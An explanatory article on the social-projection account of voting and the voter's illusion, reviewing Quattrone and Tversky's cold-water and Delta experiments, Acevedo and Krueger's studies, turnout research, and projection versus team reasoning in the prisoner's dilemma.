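# Acevedo and Krueger's social-projection account of voting and the voter's illusion

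## Why would a voter treat one vote as a sign of many?

The social-projection account of voting tries to explain why people vote in large elections, where a single ballot almost never decides who wins. The psychologists Melissa Acevedo and Joachim Krueger proposed it in "Two Egocentric Sources of the Decision to Vote", a 2004 paper in *Political Psychology*. They argued that some people vote because they see their own choice as a sign of what like-minded people will do, and because they believe their one vote matters. They built on an experiment about the "voter's illusion" that the Stanford psychologists George Quattrone and Amos Tversky had published twenty years earlier. Decision theorists disagree about whether such reasoning is a mistake.

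### The paradox of voting

Anthony Downs argued in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) that a rational citizen decides about voting as he decides about anything else: "if the returns outweigh the costs, he votes; if not, he abstains", in the line that opens Wolfinger's *The Rational Citizen Faces Election Day* (1992). Write *B* for what the citizen stands to gain if the preferred side wins, *C* for the cost of voting (the trip, the queue, the hour off work) and *p* for the chance of casting a pivotal vote, meaning one that changes who wins. A self-interested citizen then votes only if

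*p* × *B* > *C*

In a large electorate, *p* is tiny. Acevedo and Krueger quote a 1977 estimate by the psychologist Paul Meehl of about 1 in 100 million. At those odds, a citizen who puts the trouble of voting at one dollar would have to gain more than 100 million dollars from the victory for voting to be worthwhile. The paradox of voting is that millions of people vote even though hardly any of them stand to gain that much.

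The calculation favors voting more if a citizen also cares about everybody else's gains, which can make *B* very large. Political scientists also argue about *p*. Duffy and Tavits (2008) describe the chance of being pivotal as the trademark of the rational-choice theory of turnout and its most disputed part, for which researchers have substituted rough measures such as the closeness of the race or the size of the electorate. People may also vote just because they like taking part. Prelec and Bodner (2003), in *Self-signaling and self-control*, doubt that this can fully explain voting, because few people would stand for hours to vote at a broken polling booth. They offer no data for this appeal to common sense, but it seems right that voters want their votes to have an effect.

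The same arithmetic makes voting a social dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by one choice although everyone does worse if they all make it. Take the supporters of one party, and suppose that the other party's turnout is middling and fixed. For any one supporter the payoffs are roughly these:

| | Most fellow supporters vote | Most fellow supporters stay home |
|---|---|---|
| You vote | *B* − *C* | −*C* |
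| You abstain | *B* | 0 |

Staying home is better by *C* in both columns, so abstention dominates, meaning it is the better option whatever the others do. If every supporter acts on this, the party loses and each of them gets 0, when they could each have had *B* − *C* by all voting. The exception is when the other votes are tied or leave your party exactly one behind. Your ballot then affects the result, and you may do better to cast it. The chance of this is 1 in 100 million, and the formula already accounts for it.

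### Signs and causes

A single supporter has almost no control over which column of the table the party ends up in, but her own decision may be evidence about it. She likes the party about as much as its other supporters do, has about as many other things to do that day, and has decided to vote despite the rain. Other supporters are weighing much the same things, so if she decided to vote, perhaps many of them did too.

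Psychologists call this social projection, which means predicting that other people, especially similar ones, will choose as you do. People often project too much and overestimate how many others share their opinions and habits, an error called the false consensus effect. But projection need not be an error. When people really are alike, your own choice is a small piece of evidence about what the others will choose. To learn anything about who will win an election, a voter must also project more onto their own party's supporters than onto the other party's. If they projected equally onto both, they would just expect high turnout on both sides.

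An act is diagnostic of an outcome if it is evidence of that outcome, and causal if it helps bring the outcome about. In one of Prelec and Bodner's examples, taking a drink before noon is evidence of a drinking problem, though that one drink does very little to cause the problem. Voting is another of their examples. It is evidence that the voter is dedicated to the candidate, and hence that similar people will also take the trouble to vote.

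The distinction yields two rules for deciding whether to vote. Under the evidential rule, you compare how likely a win is given each of your choices:

vote if [P(win | I vote) − P(win | I abstain)] × *B* > *C*

Under the causal rule, you count only the change that your vote brings about. Let *k* stand for everything the other voters do, and keep the probability of each *k* the same whichever way you choose:

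vote if Σ P(*k*) × [P(win | I vote, *k*) − P(win | I abstain, *k*)] × *B* > *C*

The bracketed term in the causal rule is zero except at the few values of *k* where the other votes are tied or one short of a tie. The sum is therefore *p*, which gives Downs's rule again. The evidential comparison includes the same small influence, but it also lets the probability of each *k* change with your own choice, and this second part can be far larger.

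As an invented example, suppose your party has a 60% chance of winning if its supporters turn out strongly and a 40% chance if they turn out weakly. You think strong turnout is 55% likely if you find yourself voting and 45% likely if you stay home. Your party's chance of winning is then 0.55 × 0.6 + 0.45 × 0.4 = 0.51 if you vote and 0.49 if you abstain. The difference of 0.02 is two million times Meehl's figure. A victory worth a little over 50 dollars to you would justify the one-dollar trip, even though your choice does not influence any other voter.

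A modest amount of projection is enough to resolve the paradox, provided that people choose by the evidential rule. (Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about whether they should, a debate that usually centers on Newcomb's problem, a thought experiment about a very reliable predictor of one's choice.) An act with small effects can be as strong a sign as one with large effects. In Prelec and Bodner's example, taking a dollar from the collection plate when nobody is looking shows that someone is a thief just as well as taking the whole plate would.

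### The cold-water test

In *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, Quattrone and Tversky (1984) tested whether people choose acts for what they signify. They first used a setting outside politics, where the act could not cause the outcome. According to *Self-Deception In Psychology* (2023), they told the 38 undergraduates they recruited that the study was about the "psychological and medical aspects of athletics". Each student held a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water until the pain became too much.

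*Self-deception as self-signalling* (Mijović-Prelec and Prelec, 2010) reports that the experimenters then told participants that some people are born with a heart condition that means a shorter and worse life, and that the effect of exercise on their tolerance for cold would reveal whether they had it. The experimenters supported this with charts of lifespans. They told one group that a bad heart raises tolerance after exercise and the other that it lowers it. Everyone then spent a minute on an exercise bike and put their arm back in the water.

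Exercise presumably has some effect on how long people can stand cold water, but that effect should be the same in both groups. If the groups move in opposite directions, the cause must be what they were told about hearts. The students' tolerance did shift in whichever direction they had learned to associate with a long life. Accounts differ on how many students shifted, and "a majority" is the safe reading. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec report a majority, Prelec and Bodner the "vast majority", and Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a summary by anonymous graduate students, almost all.

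When the experimenters asked the 38 participants whether the information about hearts had affected how long they held out, 29 said no, according to the popular psychology site Exploring Your Mind, so at most nine admitted that it had. About 60% of those who said no also believed that they had a healthy heart.

Prelec and Bodner's model of choice has room for this behavior. They add a second kind of reward to the ordinary one:

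total utility = *u*(*x*, θ) + λ Σ *v*(θ) × [*f*(θ | *x*) − *f*(θ)]

Here *x* is the number of seconds in the water and θ is the hidden trait. The first term is the discomfort of the cold. In the second term, *v*(θ) is how relieved or anxious the student would be to discover the trait, and the bracket is how much staying in for *x* seconds changes the student's beliefs about it. The weight λ is how much a person cares about what the choice reveals. Someone who chose purely by consequences would have a λ of zero and would take the arm out at the same point regardless of what the lecture said about hearts.

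Quattrone and Tversky further concluded that many of the students who denied trying to shift their tolerance held two contradictory beliefs. These students believed they had not tried, and also believed, without being aware of it, that they had. The philosopher Alfred Mele disputes this in *Real Self-Deception* (1998). He argues that the behavior requires only that the students wanted a healthy heart and thought a suitable change in tolerance would be evidence of one, not that they had a hidden belief about what they were doing. Mijović-Prelec and Prelec reply that whatever shifted a student's tolerance had to register its natural level in order to depart from it, so the student was producing evidence as well as interpreting it favorably. Mele seems right that the experiment does not establish two contradictory beliefs. But he grants that many of the students tried to shift their tolerance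 and were motivated to produce a favorable sign, and the argument about voting requires only that.

A bigger worry is that the result may not carry over to elections. Quattrone and Tversky themselves suggested that the vagueness of pain thresholds helped produce it, since most people think they can't adjust their threshold at will. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer generalize the point in *Self-deception requires vagueness*. They hypothesize that people who intervene on their own behavior can convince themselves that they merely observed it, but only when the situation is vague enough. A trip to the polling station leaves little room for this, because people know they are voting.

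On the other hand, a voter may have less need to hide her motive from herself. Even if she knows that she is voting partly because her vote would be a sign that her fellow supporters will vote, it may still be a sign, because they may be voting for the same reason. The student who knows that he kept his arm in the water to get a favorable diagnosis can no longer treat his endurance as evidence for that diagnosis.

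### The election in Delta

In their second experiment, Quattrone and Tversky asked 315 undergraduates to imagine being supporters of Party A in an election in Delta, an invented country. According to Wikisum, Party A and its rival each had 4 million supporters, and another 4 million voters were aligned with neither.

The students then read one of two theories about what would decide the election. According to the first, supporters of both parties would turn out at equal rates, so the unaligned voters would determine the winner, though nobody could say which party they would favor. According to the second, the unaligned voters would split evenly, so the party that got more of its supporters to the polls would win.

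A vote for Party A adds exactly one to its total under either theory, and Quattrone and Tversky treated its causal impact as the same in both. The theories differ in what the vote indicates about the result. Suppose you decide to vote and infer that Party A's supporters are keen to vote this year. If unaligned voters decide the election, you learn nothing about who will win, because the rival's supporters will turn out at the same rate. If turnout among supporters decides it, their keenness is strong evidence that Party A will win. A student who chose by the causal rule would therefore be equally willing to vote in both groups, while one who chose by the evidential rule would be more willing in the group where supporters decide.

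In line with the evidential pattern, more of the students said they would vote when the result depended on Party A's supporters than when it depended on unaligned voters. Wikisum reports that they were also more inclined to think their own decision would affect other supporters of the party.

The Wikisum summary ends by complaining that the cold-water test is much the more persuasive of the two experiments, since its students actually endured the cold, whereas the voters of Delta only filled in a questionnaire. The complaint is fair, because people can say they would vote without bearing *C*, the cost of voting, which is half of the paradox. Still, a general tendency to overpromise should inflate the answers in both groups, and it would not by itself explain why one group promised more than the other.

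It is harder to say what the students had in mind, because Quattrone and Tversky's abstract supports two readings. They write that people select acts that are diagnostic of good outcomes, which requires no false belief about causes. A student could vote, feel encouraged about Party A's chances, and know that her vote won't make anyone else in Delta vote. But they also write that only the theory about supporters would let voters "imagine that they could induce other like-minded persons to vote", and to induce is to cause. Wikisum's graduate students took the illusion in this causal sense. Prelec and Bodner lean the same way when they call such voting "magical", referring to the feeling that one's own act makes other people act likewise.

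The Delta results fit either reading, since a student with either belief would be more eager to vote when turnout among supporters decides the election. They may also fit an explanation that doesn't involve other voters. When an election depends on supporters' turnout, a supporter's own vote could simply feel more important, even though it is still only one among many millions. Acevedo and Krueger used the term "belief in personal relevance" for the belief that one's own vote matters regardless of what it reveals about anyone else, and they designed their studies to separate this belief from treating one's vote as a sign of others' votes.

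## What did Acevedo and Krueger test, and what did they find?

Acevedo and Krueger ran two studies. In Study 1, 110 undergraduates imagined voting in Delta, the country that Quattrone and Tversky had invented, and answered questions about social projection and the personal relevance of their vote. In Study 2, which did not measure projection, 86 undergraduates imagined voting in the 2000 US election, then 18 months away.

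### Projection in Delta

The students in Study 1 rated how successful they expected their party to be if they themselves voted and if they abstained. The projection score is the first rating minus the second, so a student who saw their own vote as a good sign for the party scored above zero.

On average, the students rated their expected success at 5.06 out of 9 if they voted and 4.48 if they abstained. One ballot among millions can't account for a gap of 0.58. Either the students treated their own choice as evidence of what other supporters would do, or they greatly overestimated the effect of a single ballot.

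Students who projected more were slightly keener to vote. The correlation was .19, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The one-tailed p-value was .027, meaning that if projection and voting intention were unrelated, a positive correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 27 times in 1,000. A one-tailed test is defensible because the theory predicts a positive correlation. A two-tailed test, which also counts negative correlations, would have doubled the p-value to .054, just above the usual threshold of .05. The 95% confidence interval runs from about .00 to .36, so the true correlation could be anything from negligible to moderate.

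The correlation also doesn't show whether the belief or the intention to vote came first. A student who already means to vote may tell herself that her vote will help. Quattrone and Tversky could check this against their group in which unaligned voters decided the election, but Study 1 had no such group. The subtraction removes one rival explanation. A student who is just optimistic about the party will give it high ratings whether or not she votes, so the optimism cancels out.

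The 54% of students who showed no projection wanted to vote nearly as much as the others did, with an average intention of 6.51 against about 6.9. Even if projection caused this whole difference, removing it would lower the average intention in the full sample only from about 6.7 to 6.5. This is compatible with Acevedo and Krueger's claim that *some* people vote because of the voter's illusion, but it means that most of the students' willingness to vote had other causes.

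### Morning and evening voters

Study 1 also tried to find out whether students thought their vote would *cause* others to vote. Half of them imagined voting in the morning and half in the evening. In the morning, most of Delta's voters have yet to decide, so someone with a vague sense of influencing them has plenty of people to influence. By the evening most have already voted or given up on the idea. If projection moves people by giving them a feeling of influence, it should matter less to evening voters. (Morris, Sim and Girotto had earlier used timing in a similar way to study cooperation.)

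A vote does not lose its value as evidence in this way. If you and your fellow supporters think alike, your decision at seven in the evening is as good evidence of what they did at noon as a decision at seven in the morning is of what they will do. Someone who treats the vote purely as evidence should therefore care about it equally at both times.

The correlation between projection and voting intention was .19 in one group and .18 in the other, as the evidential reading predicts. But with only about 55 students in each group, the test was unlikely to contradict that reading even if it was wrong. Suppose the true correlation were .19 in the morning and zero in the evening, so that the feeling of influence explained everything. A one-tailed comparison of the two groups would detect that difference only about one time in four. Acevedo and Krueger would have needed about 675 students in total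 to detect it four times in five. The near-identical correlations mildly support the view that people treat their votes as signs, but they don't rule out a belief in influence.

It is also unclear how seriously the students took the time of day, since they only read the word "evening" on a questionnaire. A real evening voter has passed the polling station on the way to work and heard colleagues say that they have voted.

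### Wasted votes and missed chances

To measure belief in personal relevance, Acevedo and Krueger had to remove any question about what other people would do. They did this by fixing the result. The students considered four situations:

| | The preferred side wins | The preferred side loses |
|---|---|---|
| **You voted** | Your vote was on the winning side | Your vote did not prevent defeat |
| **You abstained** | The side won without you | The side lost without you |

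Once the result is known, you can't learn anything more about who won from your own choice, and your choice didn't affect the result unless the election came down to one vote. So a vote you cast should seem equally wasted whether your candidate won or lost. Acevedo and Krueger reasoned that if people feel differently about their vote depending on who won, they must be treating it as if it had affected the result.

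The students did feel differently: in the 2004 paper, a cast vote seemed more of a waste after a defeat than after a victory. Krueger and Acevedo (2002) wrote the opposite in *Why Vote?*, an article for their university's alumni magazine. The paper is the better guide to the data, but the discrepancy shows how flexible the measure is. A vote can seem wasted after a defeat because it was in vain, or after a victory because the winner didn't need it, and Acevedo and Krueger could have read either result as evidence of a belief in personal relevance.

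Disappointment could be a simpler explanation for the paper's result. People whose side loses may feel that voting was a waste of time, even if they don't believe one vote affects the outcome. Similarly, a football fan who travels across the country to see the team lose may call the trip a waste without believing that one more voice in the stands affects the score.

The feelings about abstaining are harder to explain away. Krueger and Acevedo report that a withheld vote seems more of a missed opportunity after defeat than after victory. The fan who stayed home is probably relieved to have missed the match, but an abstainer who regrets a missed opportunity seems to think that voting might have helped. Krueger and Acevedo also report that people say they are more likely to vote in future if they do not see their own vote as superfluous. This links the belief to what people say they will do,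 not to actual turnout.

Belief in personal relevance and projection were almost uncorrelated, which Acevedo and Krueger took to mean that they are separate sources of the decision to vote. This also eases a concern about the projection score, which was based on questions about the party's success and not directly about other supporters. A student who merely overrated the power of one ballot would score above zero without projecting onto anyone. If many students had done so, projection scores should have risen with belief in personal relevance, and they did not. However, two crude measures can fail to correlate even when the things they measure are related, and more than half the students had a projection score of zero.

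Study 2 was more realistic because it replaced Delta with an election the students could expect to vote in, although an imagined defeat 18 months ahead may not feel much like a real one. Invented scenarios let researchers fix the result or the time of voting while keeping everything else the same, which is impossible in a real election. Relying on students is perhaps less of a problem than it looks. In a 2008 Canadian survey, Blais and Rheault (2011, *Optimists and skeptics*) found that better-educated people were, if anything, less likely to think their vote could decide the result. A sample of undergraduates might therefore understate the belief in personal relevance.

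### Four patterns of turnout

People who vote only to express their views or do their duty would seem to have little reason to vote more in some elections than in others. Krueger and Acevedo list four patterns that they think such motives can't explain. Turnout is higher in larger electorates and in races that look close. Candidates can mobilize supporters most easily when they are slightly behind. And some people whose preferred candidate has no chance of winning vote instead for the least objectionable candidate who could win.

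The effect of size is hard to explain with Downs's rule, because a ballot is less likely to be pivotal in a larger electorate. Projection avoids this problem because a party's chances depend on the *proportion* of its supporters who vote, and your own choice is as good a sign of that proportion among a million supporters as among a thousand. Turnout therefore need not fall as the electorate grows. It probably rises because larger electorates tend to fill more powerful offices, so more is at stake.

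Acevedo and Krueger seem to concede too much when they say that the voter's illusion does not explain why close races draw more voters. A voter has no reason to project more strongly in a close race, but with the same amount of projection, her voting goes with a larger increase in her party's chance of winning. In the earlier invented example, strong turnout raised a party's chance of winning from 40% to 60%, and voting went with a 2-point increase. If the party is instead far ahead, and strong turnout raises its chance only from 97% to 99%, voting goes with an increase of just 0.2 points, so a voter who follows the evidential rule has a tenth as much reason to vote.

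By the same arithmetic, projection does not explain why the side slightly behind should be easier to mobilize than the side slightly ahead, since strong turnout is about equally valuable to both. Belief in personal relevance explains the difference better, because supporters of the leading candidate may feel that their votes are unnecessary.

The causal rule explains voting for a more viable candidate just as well as projection does. Under projection, a voter who switches may expect like-minded people to switch too. Under the causal rule, a voter in the polling booth has already made the effort to vote, and marking one name takes no more effort than another. Even a minuscule chance of affecting the contest between the two leading candidates is then better than a still smaller chance of electing the outsider.

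### How much people think one vote counts

Krueger and Acevedo expected most voters to say no if asked directly whether their own vote might make a difference, because they thought the belief that it might was implicit. Blais and Rheault asked nearly that question of 3,707 people in British Columbia and Quebec in the last week of the 2008 Canadian election campaign. Respondents could say that their single vote "will NOT" decide who won their local district or that it "COULD". Each answer was chosen by 44.5% of respondents, and 11% had no idea.

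Taken literally, "could" is correct, since there is always some chance of a tie, but who chose it is more informative. After allowing for other differences, people who felt that government did not listen to them had a 21% chance of saying that their vote could decide the race, compared with 66% for those who felt most strongly that it did. This looks like the belief in personal relevance, a general sense of mattering that extends to voting. The competitiveness of the district also mattered, but only for people who followed the news. Among the most attentive, the chance of choosing "could" rose from 6% in the least competitive districts to 58% in the most competitive, while among the least attentive it stayed at about 35%.

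Duffy and Tavits asked participants for a probability. Each session of their laboratory experiment split 20 people into two teams of ten for 20 rounds. In each round, anyone could buy a token for 18 cents, and every member of the team that bought more tokens received a dollar. Buying a token represented voting but wasn't called voting, so that civic duty wouldn't influence the decision. In four of the sessions, participants first stated the probability that their purchase decision would be decisive, and earned up to ten cents for accuracy.

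The average answer was 33%, while the true frequency was 14.9%. In case the long definition of "decisive" had confused people, Duffy and Tavits used a shorter one in one session that depended only on what the other players did. The average answer barely changed, at 32%. The gap between people's answers and the true frequency narrowed as they gained experience.

These beliefs affected choices only loosely. With other factors held at typical values, the predicted chance of buying a token was 15% for someone who saw no possibility of being decisive and 34% for someone who was certain of being decisive. By Downs's rule, everyone who put their chance of being decisive above 18% should have bought a token, but only 52% of them did. Of those who put it lower, 40% bought one anyway.

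Duffy and Tavits suggest that such overestimates may solve the paradox of voting. This is doubtful, because their participants were wrong by a factor of only about two. A voter whose true chance of being pivotal is 1 in 100 million would have to overestimate it by a factor of a million to justify a trip to the polls that costs one dollar for a victory worth 100 dollars. Perhaps people make errors that large when the numbers are so far outside their experience, but an experiment with 20 players can't show it.

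### Beliefs about closeness and real turnout

In real elections, researchers have mostly changed what people believe about how close the race is. In *One in a Million*, Gerber, Hoffman and colleagues (2020) showed some voters a poll that indicated a close race, and others a poll that did not, before the 2010 elections for US state governors. The voters revised their beliefs in response and overestimated the chance of a very close result, but their beliefs about closeness did not affect whether they voted. A much larger experiment in 2014 also found little relationship between the polls people saw and turnout.

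This counts against the idea that people vote because they overestimate their chance of being pivotal. If they did, voters who learned that the race was close should have become more likely to vote. Gerber and colleagues caution that the strength of their evidence depends on how much the opinion polls changed voters' beliefs. Voters could also learn about the race from the news, so the two groups may have believed much the same thing by election day.

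Swiss referendums avoid that difficulty because the final national poll reaches everyone at about the same time. In *Identifying the Effect of Election Closeness on Voter Turnout*, Bursztyn, Cantoni and colleagues (2023) used daily ballot counts from Geneva, where about 90% of voters vote by mail, to track turnout before and after the polls for 52 referendums. When a poll was closer by one standard deviation (a typical amount of variation between polls), turnout rose by an extra 0.4 percentage points on each of the next three days. Political advertising also increased after close polls, but only from the third day, too late to have caused the initial rise.

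The Swiss result is better evidence on whether closeness matters than the American experiments, where voters may have differed little in how close they thought the election was. It tells us less about why closeness matters. A close poll can multiply the chance of casting a pivotal vote many times and still leave it negligible, so the voters who responded to close polls were probably not applying Downs's rule with accurate numbers. They may have overestimated the effect of their own ballots, or felt that people like them needed to turn out. Nobody asked them what they inferred about other people's votes from their own.

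The Swiss data also bear on the claim that the side slightly behind is easier to mobilize. Bursztyn and colleagues found that close polls raised turnout more in places that leaned toward the trailing side, and they calculated that effects of this size could reverse some referendum results. Even a modest influence on turnout can therefore matter, which is a fair defense of Acevedo and Krueger's small correlation. In the laboratory, Duffy and Tavits found instead that the favored team was easier to mobilize. They announced before each round which team would win a tie, and that team bought more tokens. They note that this may be an artifact of their design.

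Turnout also falls when the result is largely known. *Projecting Confidence* (2021) describes research that found turnout was 12 percentage points lower in French overseas territories that voted after the release of exit polls. Every account discussed here predicts a fall. A voter who has seen the exit polls knows that her ballot won't decide the election, and she no longer needs her own choice as a clue to how her fellow supporters behaved.

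No direct replication of the voter's illusion appears to have been published between 2004 and 2026. Researchers have replicated the broader tendency to project. In 2018, Klein and colleagues confirmed the main finding of Ross, Greene and House's *The "False Consensus Effect"* (1977) in Many Labs 2, a large project that repeated well-known psychology experiments. Political scientists still study projection, though Yeandle and Ahlbäck (2026), in *Social projection and political behaviour in low-information environments*, point out that existing studies focus on wealthy democracies where information is plentiful. That work concerns how widely people think others share their views. The direct evidence on the narrower question of whether people become more willing to vote because their vote seems to be a sign of other votes still comes from students imagining an election in Delta.

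## Does the same reasoning explain cooperation in one-shot dilemmas?

Acevedo and Krueger also applied projection to the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, which two people play once, usually as strangers who cannot talk to each other. Each player either cooperates or defects. Like voting, the game is a social dilemma, because each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Many people cooperate anyway. When Khadjavi and Lange had students and prison inmates play the game, 37% of the students and 56% of the inmates cooperated. In *Why cooperate?*, Krueger and Acevedo (2003) proposed that projection can explain such choices, since a player can take her own cooperation as a sign that the other player will cooperate too.

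### How much projection does cooperation take?

Game theorists use four letters for the payoffs, with T > R > P > S. The table shows what you receive, using a common set of numbers:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **You cooperate** | R (reward) = 3 | S (sucker's payoff) = 0 |
| **You defect** | T (temptation) = 5 | P (punishment) = 1 |

Let *p* be the probability that the other player's choice matches yours, and suppose it is the same whichever choice you make. The evidential rule then compares these two values:

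value of cooperating = *p*R + (1 − *p*)S

value of defecting = *p*P + (1 − *p*)T

Cooperating has the higher value if

*p* > (T − S) / [(T − S) + (R − P)]

With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the threshold is 5/7, or about .71. The threshold is always above one half because T − S is larger than R − P.

The psychologist Robyn Dawes argued that your own choice is a legitimate sample of one for estimating how often another player will match it. As Krueger, Ullrich and Chen (2016) summarize his argument in *Expectations and Decisions in the Volunteer's Dilemma*, if you could learn nothing from a sample of one, you could learn nothing from a sample of any size, because after ignoring the first observation you would be as ignorant as before and would have to ignore the second as well, and so on.

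Suppose you have no idea how many people cooperate, so you treat every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely, and then count your own choice as the first observation. Laplace's rule of succession gives a chance of (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 2/3, that the next person chooses the same. This is just below the threshold. Cooperating is worth 2 and defecting about 2.33, so you should defect. If R were 4 instead of 3, the threshold would drop to .625 and you should cooperate.

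The size of the payoffs should therefore affect how many people cooperate, even though defection dominates in every version of the game. *Social Projection as a Source of Cooperation* (2013) counts this as a successful prediction. The result is evidence against the view that people simply follow dominance, but it is weaker evidence for projection in particular, because people who care about the other player should also cooperate more when they give up less by doing so. The threshold also implies that people differ in how strongly they project, or in whether they reason this way at all. If everyone used the same *p* in the same game, they would all make the same choice.

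Cooperation takes much more projection than voting does. In the invented election described earlier, a voter's choice changed the chance of a strong turnout by 10 percentage points, which was enough to justify a trip to the polls that took little effort. In the prisoner's dilemma, your choice must change the chance that the other player cooperates by more than 40 points, from 29% if you defect to 71% if you cooperate.

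Experience makes this harder. If you have watched 100 strangers play and half of them cooperated, the same formula gives a *p* of only .505, since your own choice is now one observation among 101. Projection should therefore matter most to people who know little about how others behave. Anyone who expects a 71% match in a population where half cooperate is also wrong about the average stranger, because two randomly chosen players will match only half the time. (A near copy of yourself would be a different matter, and philosophers argue about that case under the name of the twin prisoner's dilemma.)

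### When the other player's choice is known

If people cooperate because they take their own choice as a sign of the other player's, they should stop once they know what the other player did. Shafir and Tversky tested this in 1992 with 80 Princeton undergraduates, who played a series of games that included several prisoner's dilemmas. In some rounds the students learned the other player's choice before making their own. They cooperated 3% of the time when they knew the other player had defected, 16% when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37% when they did not know.

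Projection predicts this, and it is hard to explain in most other ways. In a typical game of theirs, T was 85, R was 75, P was 30 and S was 25. The threshold for those payoffs is .57, so even the ignorant player, with a *p* of 2/3, should cooperate until the other's choice is known.

Concern for the other player cannot explain the whole pattern. The other player must either cooperate or defect, so someone who cooperates out of concern without knowing which should also want to cooperate in at least one of the two cases where the choice is known. Concern can then account for at most 3 + 16 = 19 of the 37 percentage points. If you defect against a known cooperator, you gain 10 points and the other player loses 50. Caring a fifth as much about their points as about your own is therefore enough reason to cooperate, yet the students defected 84% of the time in this case.

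Krueger (2008), in *Methodological individualism in experimental games*, used a weaker argument against this explanation, that concern for others would make cooperation the dominant choice only if people cared more about others than about themselves. That is wrong for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. With these, cooperation dominates for anyone who values the other player's payoff more than two thirds as much as their own, though that is still a lot of concern for an anonymous stranger.

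Shafir and Tversky attributed the behavior to "quasi-magical thinking" rather than to a calculation of the value of evidence. By this they meant that people act as if they could influence the other player, although they don't really believe it. The students may also not have considered the other player's two possible choices separately, and so not noticed that they would defect in both cases. Busemeyer and Pothos, in *Social projection and a quantum approach for behavior in Prisoner's Dilemma*, offer another explanation, based on the mathematics of quantum probability. In ordinary probability, the cooperation rate under uncertainty should be an average of the two rates under certainty, which were 3% and 16%, but it was 37%. Quantum probability relaxes this rule, so it can accommodate the numbers, but projection explains them more intuitively.

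### Evidence or influence?

Morris, Sim and Girotto (1998) looked for an illusion of control by varying the order of play. Some players chose before their opponent and others chose after, but none knew the opponent's choice when they made their own. The players who went first cooperated more, which suggests that some of them felt they could influence an opponent who had yet to decide.

The result conflicts with Acevedo and Krueger's voting study, which found no timing effect among imaginary morning and evening voters but was too small to settle the matter. The illusion may also be stronger in the game than in an election, because it is easier to imagine influencing one opponent than millions of fellow supporters. Besides control, another possible explanation of the order effect is that a choice already made seems more definite than one still to come. This could prompt players to consider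 each of the opponent's possible choices separately and see that defecting is better in both cases. On balance, Morris, Sim and Girotto's experiment is a good reason to doubt that all cooperators treat their choice purely as evidence.

In their 2005 prisoner's dilemma experiments, Acevedo and Krueger found the evidential pattern when people faced another person but not when they faced a non-human opponent. This makes sense if people project only onto those they see as similar to themselves. But a player who cooperates out of kindness also has no reason to be kind to a machine, and one who vaguely feels able to influence the opponent may not feel this about a machine. The comparison shows that it matters whether the opponent is human, but not whether projection, kindness or a sense of influence matters most.

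### Choosing first and projecting afterwards

People who cooperate tend to expect cooperation, and people who defect tend to expect defection. Toma and Woltin (2012), in *Motivational and Contextual Considerations Concerning the Social Projection Hypothesis*, also cite a 2007 study by Krueger and Acevedo in which people who projected more strongly were more likely to cooperate. But the choice may come first, as with the students' intention to vote. Someone may cooperate because it seems decent, and only then conclude that other people are probably decent too. Berger (2018), in *Co-action equilibrium fails to predict choices in mixed-strategy settings*, points out that using your own choice to predict other people's is relatively uncontroversial once you have made it. Using those predictions to make the choice is controversial.

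For projection to cause cooperation, players must predict, before deciding, what the other player will probably do if they cooperate and what the other player will probably do if they defect. Krueger argues that people can do this because they realize that most others will probably make the same choice as they do, whichever choice that is. Krueger, Ullrich and Chen add that anyone who accepts projection as a way of predicting others cannot ignore it when deciding. These arguments are about whether people could or should reason this way, and they are not evidence that people do.

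Toma and Woltin describe experiments suggesting that cooperation can also influence projection. Participants projected their own traits onto a partner more strongly when they expected to cooperate than when they expected to compete. In later studies, participants projected when joint success seemed likely but not when it seemed unlikely. Even when success seemed likely, they projected only if they had been led to credit it to their own characteristics rather than the partner's. So projection depends partly on what people expect and want. The experiments measured projection of personality traits, which may work differently from projection of a choice, but they make it risky to attribute a correlation between projection and cooperation to projection alone.

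Toma and Woltin were responding to a 2012 article by Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone, which *Psychological Inquiry* published with nine commentaries. Krueger and his colleagues argued that projection explains cooperation better than either moral motives or errors of reasoning do. Part of their evidence was an experiment called "last-minute intrigue", in which participants predicted whether a player would accept a late chance to change a choice. In one version only that player's choice would change, and in the other both players' choices would flip. Most participants predicted that a cooperator would agree to change only their own choice but decline to flip both, and that a defector would do the reverse.

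Krueger, DiDonato and Freestone thought that only projection could explain these predictions. Colman and Pulford (2012) replied that ordinary game theory explains them too. With the usual payoffs, a cooperator who is 80% sure that the other player has cooperated can expect 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 from keeping both choices and 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 5 = 1.8 from flipping both. She should therefore decline the joint switch. This involves no evidential reasoning, because the switch would change what the other player does. If she can switch only her own choice, she gains by defecting.

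Colman and Pulford are right about this. The participants evidently assumed that players expect others to match their choice once they have made it. Almost nobody disputes that players expect this, and the experiment cannot show that the expectation led to the original choice. In their reply to the commentaries, Krueger and his coauthors conceded that their model could not explain all the data, but defended it as a simple model that explains cooperation in many games with a single quantity, the strength of projection.

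### Team reasoning

Colman and other critics of projection prefer to explain cooperation by team reasoning. A player who reasons in the standard way asks "What do I want, and what should I do to achieve it?", whereas a team reasoner asks what *we* want and then does her part. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, apply this to the prisoner's dilemma by adding the two players' payoffs. The total is 6 (3 + 3) if both cooperate, 5 if only one defects and 2 if both defect, so a team reasoner who is confident that the other player is also a team reasoner will cooperate.

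Team reasoning is most attractive in a simpler game called Hi-Lo, in which two players each choose High or Low. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone chooses High, but standard game theory cannot explain why, since each player should choose High only if the other does. A team reasoner chooses High because that is best for the pair. Krueger replied that projection also solves the game. If the other player matches you with probability *p*, High is worth 2*p* and Low is worth *p*, so High is better for any *p* above zero. The threshold formula gives the same answer, because T and S are equal in this game.

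Krueger also compared team reasoning to the "group mind", an idea psychologists abandoned because nobody could explain how a group could have mental states. This is unfair to Gold and Colman's version, in which individuals do the thinking but treat the group as the unit that acts. Krueger's point about prediction is better. Some team reasoners will do their part only if they think the others probably will too, so they also need beliefs about what others will choose. But they could get those beliefs from any source, including past experience, while Krueger's explanation requires the beliefs to change with the player's own choice.

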